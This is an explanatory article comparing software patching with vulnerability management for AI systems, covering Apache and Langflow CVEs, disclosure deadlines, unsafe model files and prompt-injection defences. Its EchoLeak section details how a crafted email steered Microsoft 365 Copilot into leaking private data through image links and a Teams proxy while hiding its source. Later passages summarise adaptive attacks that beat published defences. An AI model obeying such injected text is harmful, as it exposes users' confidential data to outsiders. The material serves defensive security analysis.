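# Vulnerability management and alleviation for AI systems, compared with software patching

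## How software vulnerabilities are managed, and what changes with machine learning

Vulnerability management means finding security weaknesses in computer systems, telling the people who can act on them, and removing the weaknesses or limiting the harm they allow. For ordinary software, this usually ends with a patch, an update that the maker distributes to replace the faulty code. Machine-learning systems get much of their behaviour from data instead of written instructions. They also contain ordinary code, which can usually be patched in the same way, but no patch is available for many flaws in the part learned from data.

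A widely used definition of a vulnerability comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports. It covers any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Such conditions can come from a coding mistake, a configuration choice, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between two systems or a change in the system's environment. Because the definition doesn't require a coding mistake, it can also apply to machine learning. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) started from this definition in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* and worked through what would happen if the security community treated flaws in machine learning systems like any other flaws. They followed FIRST, a global association of incident response teams, in dividing the work into six services: discovery, report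 intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

### One flaw in a web server

In their example of the conventional process, a scanner determines that a web server runs Apache version 2.2.31, a lookup links that version to the vulnerability CVE-2017-9788, and the owner should update. Public records from 2017 contain the details that the example leaves out.

Apache HTTP Server is a free program that delivers web pages. Its mod_auth_digest module handles a type of password login in which the visitor's browser sends a header made of key=value pairs. *CVE-2017-9788* (Rowe, 2017) reports that the module did not clear the slot that held each value before it read the next pair. If a visitor sent a header whose first key had no equals sign, the server could crash or return whatever the previous request had left in memory, possibly someone else's confidential data.

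Intake began when Robert Święcki reported the flaw he had discovered, on 28 June 2017 according to Apache's list of fixed vulnerabilities. During analysis, Apache's developers traced the cause, rated the flaw "important" and established that it affected all versions through 2.2.33 and 2.4.26. Coordination, which means gathering what the finder knows and passing it to whoever needs it, took little work because there was only one finder and one vendor. Disclosure came on 11 July, thirteen days after the report, when Apache made the issue public and released the corrected versions 2.4.27 and 2.2.34.

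Response took longer, because many owners get Apache through another company. Red Hat packages Apache with its own products, and its tracking entry, *CVE-2017-9788 httpd* (2017), lists thirteen updates released between 15 August and 21 November. Some customers therefore waited more than four months after the original release. In the meantime, Rowe suggested configuring the server to reject headers with the telltale pattern. Red Hat told owners who did not use this type of login to stop loading the module, and gave them a command to check that it was no longer loaded.

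The label CVE-2017-9788 connected all of this. A CVE identifier is a public number for one vulnerability in a product, and about 120 organisations could assign them when Spring and colleagues wrote. There were about 1,500 identifiers from the first year, 1999, and about 140,000 in total by August 2020. The United States' National Vulnerability Database accepts only vulnerabilities that have one, so in practice a government order to patch "all known vulnerabilities" covers only those with an identifier. Spring and colleagues concluded that identifiers drive the work more than the vulnerabilities themselves do.

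The Apache case went smoothly for several reasons. The product had version numbers, so a scanner could tell vulnerable copies from unaffected ones without attacking them. One organisation was responsible for the code. The flaw was in a particular place, and the fix was small enough that Red Hat's entry points to a single revision of the source. Testing was also straightforward because the advisory described the header that triggered the flaw, so a tester could send that header to the new version. An owner could also scan again to check that the version number had changed.

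Even in this case, the process depended on a vendor still willing to maintain the product. Version 2.2.34 was the last release in its line. On 12 July, the day after that version came out, Apache received a report of a different flaw that affected it. Apache published a source patch for the old line, but it lists the next version as "never released", and it encouraged owners to migrate to the newer line.

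### The 90-day window

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor first, so that the vendor can act before attackers learn of it. The finder usually also sets a deadline, because without one the vendor could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised a 90-day limit. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, Project Zero published the details if the vendor missed the limit, unless the vendor could promise a patch within another 14 days. If the vendor met the limit, Project Zero waited a further 30 days before publishing, to give users time to install the patch. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the limit was seven days.

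In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of the 90+30 rule in *Policy and Disclosure* and gave language models as the reason. They help attackers find flaws, make it more likely that several people find the same one, and speed up deriving an attack from a published patch. Silvanovich called zero delay between patch and attack "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the new rule, described in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team publishes a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. That window falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days after Silvanovich's post, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure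 policy timelines* (2026) cut that company's window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest.

Apache's own list supports the point about rediscovery. It credits only Święcki with finding the 2017 flaw. In 2026, Anthropic's scanner reported a critical flaw on 26 October, two Google researchers reported the same one on 3 November, and Apache released the fix on 11 November. The list credits ten finders for a moderate flaw fixed that June. The public evidence on the speed of attack is more anecdotal. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand, with a language model's help, took half an hour to build an attack on the web framework React from its published patches, a task that used to take experienced people days.

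Marcus Hutchins, a researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, doubts that shorter deadlines will help and expects that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". A deadline also produces a patch only where one is possible, and both new policies allow some exceptions. Project Zero may still give hardware flaws extra time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will negotiate over software that is hard to deploy and flaws that require a change to a technical standard. A model that its developer would have to retrain seems closer to these exceptions than to a web server.

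### Fix, mitigation, alleviation

Security practitioners distinguish fixes from mitigations. A fix, or remediation, removes the cause. The owner either installs a patch that removes the vulnerable code or retires the system. A mitigation makes an attack harder or less harmful but leaves the cause in place. Version 2.4.27 was a fix, whereas rejecting suspicious headers was a mitigation, since the module behind the rule still failed to clear its memory.

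An exploit is an input or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability, and one vulnerability can have many exploits. In the Apache case, each malformed header was a separate exploit, and clearing the memory slot stopped them all. A rule that rejected only one such header would have stopped one exploit and left the vulnerability open to others. This is a constant difficulty in machine learning, where a developer can often show that a known attack no longer works but can't show that similar attacks also fail.

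Retraining fits neither category well. Unlike a mitigation in the usual sense, it changes the vulnerable component itself, but it may only make the bad behaviour rarer. The term "vulnerability alleviation" has no settled standard definition. From here on, it means anything that reduces a vulnerability while the cause remains, including protective measures around a model and partial retraining of it.

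### What there is to update in an AI system

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the AI model, which is only the numbers that training produces, from the AI system, which also includes the software, sensors, rules and hardware around it. Whether a conventional patch can fix a flaw depends a good deal on which part the flaw is in.

| Part | What it is | What an update consists of |
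|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or records a model learns from | Correcting or removing items, then training again; existing models stay as they were |
| Training algorithm | The procedure that turns data into a model | Changing the procedure, then training again |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Further training or a fresh start, tests for new damage, and replacement of every copy in use |
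| Serving code | Ordinary software that loads the weights and answers requests | A code patch with a new version number |
| Prompts | Standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text | Editing the text, with no guarantee that the model will comply |
| Tools | Other programs the model can operate, such as search or email | Removing a tool, narrowing its permissions or requiring a person's approval |
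| Filters | Separate checks on what enters or leaves the model | A new rule or a retrained checker, with the model behind it unchanged |

In principle, vulnerabilities in the serving code can be managed like those in any other software. Spring and colleagues gave the example of memory errors in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, which receive CVE identifiers and patches as errors in other libraries do. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, pointed out that most AI systems consist of models inside many layers of such software, and that attackers target the weakest point, whatever kind it is. Changing a model's tools or permissions can also fix a vulnerability completely if the vulnerability lay in how the model was connected to other systems. For example, if a model never needed to send email, removing its email tool permanently closes that route.

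Vulnerabilities in a model's weights are harder to fix than the Apache one was. Musser and colleagues traced AI vulnerabilities to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which is often hard to predict before training has finished. A developer who sees the bad behaviour may have no faulty line of code to look for. Retraining can be expensive, and it can worsen the model's performance on harmless inputs, which is known as regression. Nobody can test every possible input to confirm that the new version is sound. If the developer has published the weights, replacing the official copy does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

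The scanner has trouble as well. Makers of proprietary products rarely reveal which model or algorithm is inside, and Spring and colleagues expected that security teams would have to find vulnerable systems mostly by hand, from annotated inventories. They noticed a clash of habits too. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to publish with no advance warning to anyone, which most security practitioners would regard as a breach of manners or worse. (Whether a flaw in a model should have a CVE identifier at all is a separate dispute.)

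It can even be unclear whether there is a vulnerability to report. Musser and colleagues used the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. The system may fail, but the person may be trying to evade it or just shading their eyes from the sun. The Apache module should not have returned another visitor's data under any reading of its purpose. For a model, somebody often has to decide first how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

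### Four claims about the difference

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from conventional ones, allowing for exceptions to each. The claims are best treated as hypotheses, because each implies a prediction about what will happen after someone finds and reports a flaw, and that prediction may be wrong.

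The first claim is that machine-learning flaws may be harder to patch than software flaws. Lohn and Hoffman wrote that patches for them often fix the problem only partly and are expensive or greatly reduce performance. Their main evidence concerns image classifiers, which can be fooled by subtle noise in a picture. The winning entry in one competition to correct this weakness trained on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. They also cited OpenAI's decision to leave a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 unfixed, because correcting the data and retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. In the competition nobody knew how to fix the flaw, while OpenAI had an option but judged the bug not critical enough to justify the price. A case in which a developer cheaply removed the cause of a flaw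 without harming the model elsewhere would count against the claim.

Many machine-learning systems may be inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or will not fix it. Besides cost, lost performance and the lack of any complete fix, Lohn and Hoffman cited the problem that protecting against one attack can assist another. For example, a defence that stops people from altering an image to hide a tank may make it easier to add a false one. They compared inherently vulnerable systems to Windows XP in Britain's National Health Service, which had no patch available for a known vulnerability when the WannaCry attack hit in 2017. They advised informing users as well as vendors, because users are the ones accepting any risk the vendor cannot remove.

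Conventional computing also has flaws with no fix. Sinha and colleagues cited Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure part of the internet's routing that is too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry patches particular exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds further layers of defence. This amounts to alleviation, which suggests that AI systems differ from conventional software in how often a flaw has no fix. Musser and colleagues expected AI developers to rely more on mitigation and to keep systems with known vulnerabilities online, but Lohn is one of their co-authors, so this is not independent support.

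Lohn and Hoffman also argued that vulnerabilities can be specific to each user. A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner may accept a deceptive image that would fail on every other phone of the same model. One patch may then not suit everybody, and it is no longer possible to tell who is at risk from the version number. This seems right for systems that keep learning on the device, but it applies much less to a chatbot that runs one set of weights for all its customers. A flaw in those weights can affect everyone, but the developer can also replace them for everyone at once.

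The last claim is that proof-of-concept exploits, which finders use to show that an attack is possible, are less practically useful for machine learning. Lohn and Hoffman described them as brittle and prone to fail. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system fails if the system detects the launcher in one frame taken from a bad angle. Lohn and Hoffman still recommended that finders put more effort into supplying such exploits. Where a scanner can't identify a vulnerable system by its version number, the security team has to try the attack to find out, and publishing the exploit does little harm if it makes a poor weapon.

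That second step is the weakest part of the brief. Lohn and Hoffman published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and their examples come largely from image recognition, where an attacker has to deal with lighting, distance and camera angle. Someone attacking a language model may only have to paste in text. If such exploits work reliably on deployed products, defenders still need them for testing, but publishing them is no longer low-risk.

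## Langflow and other code flaws in AI software: where ordinary patching works

Langflow is a free, open-source program for building AI agents and workflows. A user connects components on screen, such as a language model, a database and a search tool, and saves the result as a "flow" that other programs can call over a network. In June 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-55255, a flaw that let one user run another user's flows. The mistake was in Langflow's own code, not in any model's weights, so the process that worked for Apache should have worked here too, and it mostly did.

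### A missing ownership check

When a program calls a flow, Langflow looks it up by name or by a long random ID. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) explains that the lookup by name checked whether the flow belonged to the caller, but the lookup by ID did not. Anyone with an account on the server could therefore run another user's flow by supplying its ID. The flow would run with its owner's credentials, and people often store keys for paid model services, cloud accounts and databases directly in their flows. This error, called an insecure direct object reference, is common in web applications that contain no AI.

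The repair was equally ordinary. The developers made the shared lookup function check ownership on both paths. Miggo's *CVE-2026-55255*, a copy of the project's advisory, dates the change to 22 April 2026 and gives 1.9.1 as the first version to include it. Corgea's *CVE-2026-55255*, another copy, adds that the developers put further checks on a group of related routes and wrote tests that repeat the finders' attack. Those tests should fail if a later change brings the flaw back.

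Some public records of the flaw listed the wrong fixed version. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), the record behind the identifier, appeared on 23 June and gave 1.9.2 as the first safe version. NVD, the National Vulnerability Database, later corrected this to 1.9.1, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-221* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in Python packages, still had the wrong number after an update on 26 June. This mistake was fairly harmless, since it would only make a scanner raise a false alarm about a repaired copy.

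The records also give different CVSS severity scores. MITRE's lists 9.9 out of 10, while GitLab's lists 8.4. The whole gap comes from differing judgements about whether the attack is easy or hard to carry out.

### Who exploited it

Clark's evidence favours "hard". He directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, which saw the first known exploitation on 25 June, two days after the CVE record appeared. Nobody can feasibly guess a flow's ID, so the attacker first got some IDs from another part of the server that listed them. The attacker then sent two requests, asking the flows to leak API keys. Clark does not report that the attacker received any.

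The same operator spent far more effort on CVE-2026-33017, another Langflow flaw, which lets an attacker run code on the server without an account. Its severity score is lower, at 9.3, but attackers were using it within about 20 hours of its disclosure, and Clark puts the number of servers under attack at about 7,000. He concludes that severity scores are a poor guide to what attackers will do. He makes an exception for hosting services shared by many customers, where the ownership flaw may be the only way to reach another customer's flows.

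Silvanovich's working assumption that attackers act the moment a patch is public fits CVE-2026-33017 well, but CVE-2026-55255 less well. Anyone could read the fix for CVE-2026-55255 in Langflow's public code from 22 April, yet the first known attack came two months later. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

### Three days to fix it

On 7 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2026-55255 to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have used. The NVD entry shows that CISA attached Clark's post as a reference, so the listing may rest largely on one company's sighting of one operator.

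A listing has legal consequences for federal civilian agencies. Under Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, an agency's deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. CISA had already rated the Langflow flaw not automatable and its impact total. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each combination of these factors. The listing changed the deadlines for this flaw as follows.

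| Affected machine | Deadline before the listing | Deadline after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from a public network | 14 days | 3 days, with a forensic check for intruders |
| Not reachable from a public network | The next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild | 14 days |

The NVD entry therefore gives 10 July as the due date. Agencies had to follow the vendor's instructions, or stop using Langflow if no mitigation was available. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the deadlines can change with the facts, for example if an agency takes a machine off the internet.

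The forensic check is needed because a patch does not remove an attacker who got in before it was installed. According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA's guidance recommends that agencies save evidence, such as the contents of memory, before they install the patch. Agencies should do both within 24 hours of the listing and produce a report on any intrusion within 72 hours.

The directive does not directly bind private companies, including federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with this in mind, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, will require cloud providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

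### Files that run code when opened

Langflow is recognisably a program, so its owners expect to patch it. Files of model weights can also contain code, although they look like data and people tend to treat them that way. Developers have often shared weights in pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and those instructions can include function calls. An attacker can add a call that runs a command of their choosing as soon as a program loads the file, before anyone has asked the model a question.

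Safer formats fix this by leaving out the instructions. For example, a file in the safetensors format, developed by the company Hugging Face, has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only has to copy the numbers into memory, and an attacker can't insert a function call because the format has no way to express one. Scanning pickle files for suspicious calls, by contrast, only mitigates the problem.

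A safe file format is only a partial fix. A program that still accepts pickle files remains vulnerable, even if its owner also has files in the safe format. The format also doesn't affect how the model behaves once loaded, so the file can still contain weights that someone has tampered with.

Prompts can contain code too. Microsoft's Prompty format stores a prompt and its settings together in a text file, and CVE-2026-73299 is a flaw involving its templates. A template is text with gaps that a program fills in, for example with a customer's name. Some template languages also allow small expressions, which the program evaluates as it fills the gaps. If the program doesn't restrict those expressions, a template from a stranger may be able to run code on the machine that opens it. Developers can generally remove the danger by choosing a template language that only fills gaps, or reduce it by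 limiting what the expressions can access.

### The same mistake in different projects

Langflow's developers had dealt with missing ownership checks before. OSV's *GHSA-8c4j-f57c-35cf* (2026) describes a flaw from March that let any logged-in user read, change or delete other people's flows. OSV's *CVE-2026-33760* describes another missing check, which version 1.9.0 fixed. One function in the same source file already had the correct check. Each patch worked, but it corrected only the reported location.

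The same thing happens between projects. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 GitHub repositories of software for training, running and connecting models. They also gathered 251 vulnerabilities that finders or vendors had disclosed in 18 projects since January 2024. For 232 of these, the public details showed what triggered the flaw, and the team grouped them by the software's task and the type of mistake.

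Several combinations recurred. In 16 cases across 4 projects, requests could exhaust a model server's resources, and in 13 cases, also across 4 projects, attackers could bypass access controls. Another 11 cases, in 7 projects, let an attacker choose a web address for the server to fetch. Unsafe loading of model files accounted for 9 cases in 5 projects. These four patterns make up only about a fifth of the 232 cases, and the sample depends on where people happened to look for flaws. The figures therefore show that mistakes recur, but not how common that is across all such software.

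One example involves pickle-style loading. LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for further training of models, let users specify the path to an adapter, a small file of extra weights. The program loaded the file in a way that could run code hidden inside it (CVE-2025-53002). Another training tool, ms-swift, had an equivalent flaw. Its developers had written their own version of the feature, which passed the path through a system command before it reached the same unsafe loading function. A search for copied code could easily miss this flaw, because the projects shared a design rather than code.

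Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a set of language-model agents, to look for such cases. The agents take a known flaw, work out the conditions it needs, look for parts of another project that do a similar job, and try to confirm any suspected flaw with a working test. Starting from 8 known flaws, InfraScope searched 20 repositories and reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. This work and a separate study of the agent program OpenClaw together uncovered more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and 4 had CVE identifiers when the paper came out.

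This strains the conventional process. An owner of ms-swift who watched only for notices about that product would have missed the LLaMA-Factory disclosure, while an attacker who read it could have looked for similar tools.

### When a model's output reaches the code

In all these cases an attacker could succeed without any output from the model, but some other flaws depend on what the model writes. For example, a program might ask a language model to write a formula and then run whatever it returns. An attacker may use prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the model reads, to get the model to write something harmful, which the program will then run.

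Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied how common these flaws are in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components taken from Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and found 2,888. Five researchers independently traced how each attack worked and settled disagreements by discussion. Only 41 of the flaws, or 1.4 percent, needed a language model to act. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the team left out cases with too little evidence.

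The most common kind, with 20 of the 41 cases, was a program running code or expressions that a model had written. Seven cases involved database queries written by a model, seven involved a model's choice or use of tools, and seven came from programs that displayed or interpreted model output unsafely. Just over half of the 41 were rated "critical" in severity, a larger share than among other flaws. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's abstract and main text give different figures.

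Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws. They combined five repair agents with four language models and gave each of the 20 combinations a description of the flaw without the solution. A repair had to block several variations of the attack and keep the program's normal functions working. The agents did worse on flaws that involved a model, where their first-attempt success rate fell by an average of 10.8 percent. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the agent repaired nothing in at least one category, though the categories are small and one of the hardest contained only four flaws. On average, 72.3 percent of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both, often because the agent stopped the attack by breaking the feature or kept the feature without stopping the attack.

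These results concern automated repair of flaws that human maintainers had already patched, and the researchers used those patches as their reference. A developer can usually fix such a flaw by no longer running the model's output as code, or by accepting only a short list of permitted operations. The model may still write something harmful when an attacker tells it to, but the program will no longer carry it out. Because the fix is in the program and not the model, the researchers could test it reliably by replaying fixed attack text, without having to predict what a live model would produce.

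### Keeping up with releases and knowing what is installed

Conventional patching tools work almost unchanged for flaws in code. The Langflow flaw had an identifier, a corrected version and a repeatable test, much as the Apache flaw did. This is consistent with Lohn and Hoffman's claim that machine-learning flaws are harder to patch, which was about the learned part of a system.

The pace of new flaws is harder to manage. An agency that moved to version 1.9.1 by 10 July was not safe for long. By 22 July, CISA had listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0770 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds DD-WRT, Langflow and WordPress flaws*). In early August it listed CVE-2026-9198, which according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 and can be exploited without an account. AhnLab's *Langflow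 OSS Security Update Advisory* describes further flaws in versions up to 1.10.3. Owners of software like this probably need a regular upgrade routine, because treating each flaw as a separate emergency would mean starting again every few weeks.

A three-day deadline also works only if the owner can find every affected copy in that time. Langflow has a package name and a version number, so a scanner can usually find it. Model files are easier to miss. Someone may have downloaded one by hand and left it on a shared drive, where a tool that reads lists of installed packages won't find it. CVE identifiers don't help much either, because they usually refer to flaws in the program that loads a file unsafely, not to the malicious file itself.

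Some organisations keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets, but somebody still has to fill them in. Useful details about a model file include its source, a checksum that identifies the exact copy, its format and the programs that load it. With those details, an owner who read about the LLaMA-Factory flaw could look up every pickle file in the organisation and see which other tools open them.

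## EchoLeak: prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's own emails, files and chats. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an outsider steal some of that material by sending the employee an email. The attack relied on prompt injection, as did some of the flaws Ma and colleagues collected. Developers could usually fix those flaws by no longer running the model's output as code. Microsoft could not do the equivalent, because Copilot's output is the answer the user asked for.

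### How the email got data out

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mailbox, documents, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the text that its language model reads. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how Aim's researchers turned it into a leak. Four things had to happen:

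1. An untrusted email entered the model's context, meaning the text it reads before answering. The researchers wrote a long email that covered many common workplace topics, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. Microsoft had a classifier to keep out emails with instructions for the model, but it missed this one because the researchers addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI.
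2. The model followed the instructions anyway.
3. The model put private data into its answer. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image.
4. The data reached an outside server. A browser loads images automatically, and its request for this one contained the stolen information.

Two safeguards should have stopped the last step. Copilot's filter removed external links and images from its answers, but did not recognise an alternative way of writing them. The Copilot web page also let the browser load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, so the researchers sent the data out through it.

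Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. The attacker also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should not refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. The attacker could get anything in the model's context, including earlier messages in the chat and any documents Copilot had fetched, but not files outside that context.

### Five months from report to disclosure

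Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft reserved a CVE identifier on 9 April. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repair work to April and the complete fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE record and Aim's findings both came out on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had not affected any customers.

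Coordinated disclosure worked much as intended here, although it was slow. At least 131 days passed between the report and publication. If Aim had followed the 90-day rule that Project Zero now uses, it would have published by 1 May at the latest, possibly before the fix was complete.

Little is public about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention, partly from second-hand reports, an option to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts, and a filter that strips the overlooked kinds of links and images from incoming content. In July, Microsoft (2025) published a general account of its defences against prompt injection, which does not name EchoLeak but describes blocking known ways of getting data out, including images and some untrusted links. If these accounts are right, Microsoft reduced Copilot's exposure to external messages and blocked the routes for getting data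 out, but left the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email much the same.

Whether this counts as a fix depends on how the vulnerability is defined. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. By that standard, blocking the route by which data could leave fixed EchoLeak. Security practitioners would usually call this a mitigation, because the cause remained. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft considered the flaw fully mitigated.

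### A CVE record with no version to check

An owner of the Apache server could look up the affected versions, scan for them, install a patch and scan again. None of this is possible for Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the EchoLeak record, has only a dash in place of the affected version. It also has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which applies to products that run only on the provider's machines.

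Cloud providers used to say nothing about flaws they had repaired themselves, reasoning that customers with nothing to install did not need to know. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even if customers had nothing to do. Microsoft cited openness and the chance for the industry to learn from past flaws. It also added a filter for customers who wanted to skip these records. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* describes a similar policy at Google, which uses the same tag for such records.

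For a customer, the record is a notice of something that has already happened. It might prompt a security team to look through old logs or reconsider which files Copilot may read. But the team can confirm the repair only by attempting the attack, and even a failed attempt would be little evidence that other versions of the attack would fail too.

A single identifier also fits a chain of weaknesses awkwardly. Ravia counted three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain, while Microsoft assigned one CVE. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) offer some support for either count. They tell assigners to consider whether a vendor could fix each flaw independently, but also to treat conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability. The rules advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" detector as a vulnerability, with exceptions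 such as a specific flaw in how the vendor built the detector. New wording that gets past Microsoft's classifier would therefore not normally receive an identifier on its own, although a resulting data leak could.

### Why SQL injection has a standard fix

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Many websites build database commands in the language SQL using text that visitors type into forms. If a visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may run it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the command has marked slots for values and the program supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

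A language model has no such slots. It receives Copilot's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from everything before it. A developer can mark the email as data and train the model to ignore commands inside the marks, but no part of the model enforces that rule, so this only makes the model less likely to follow commands in the email.

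For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. Security staff who know SQL injection may expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection, but he thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. In EchoLeak, the email's sender could not read the company's files, but Copilot could. Developers can fix this flaw in a conventional program, but he argues that they should assume someone will eventually confuse a language model, and limit what can happen next. They should also log failed attempts to use tools, since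 an attacker will probably need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

David C's argument is convincing about the model itself. But parameterised queries protect a database by keeping malicious text out of the place where it could act as a command, not by helping the database spot it. The designer of an AI system can attempt something similar outside the model, and David C recommends safeguards of this kind. He worries that developers will add models to most applications before they add the safeguards. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and developers adopted better defaults only after years of breaches.

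### Marking and filtering what goes in

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. All current defences meant to stop the model from being misled are probabilistic.

One example is Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that changes untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Spotlighting may put markers around the text, insert a special character between the words or encode the whole passage. It also tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text. Another example is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks, which flags suspicious text before the model can act on it.

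Defences like these often do well in tests with a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to each defence. Some were defences against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. In most of the tests, a program proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve its next attempt. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

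AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and a reported 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against both defenses.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
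| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

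Some of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the user's task. The EchoLeak email worked similarly, by resembling ordinary business email. A classifier strict enough to catch such text would also block more legitimate messages, and Nasr and colleagues found that detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The tests also assume a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the tests of detectors, the attacking program could see the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing a stranger's Copilot would not normally see. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an attack on a real company would work, but they do show that a defence's success against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of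 safety. On a selected group of tests, the human participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It also advises developers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems to contain them.

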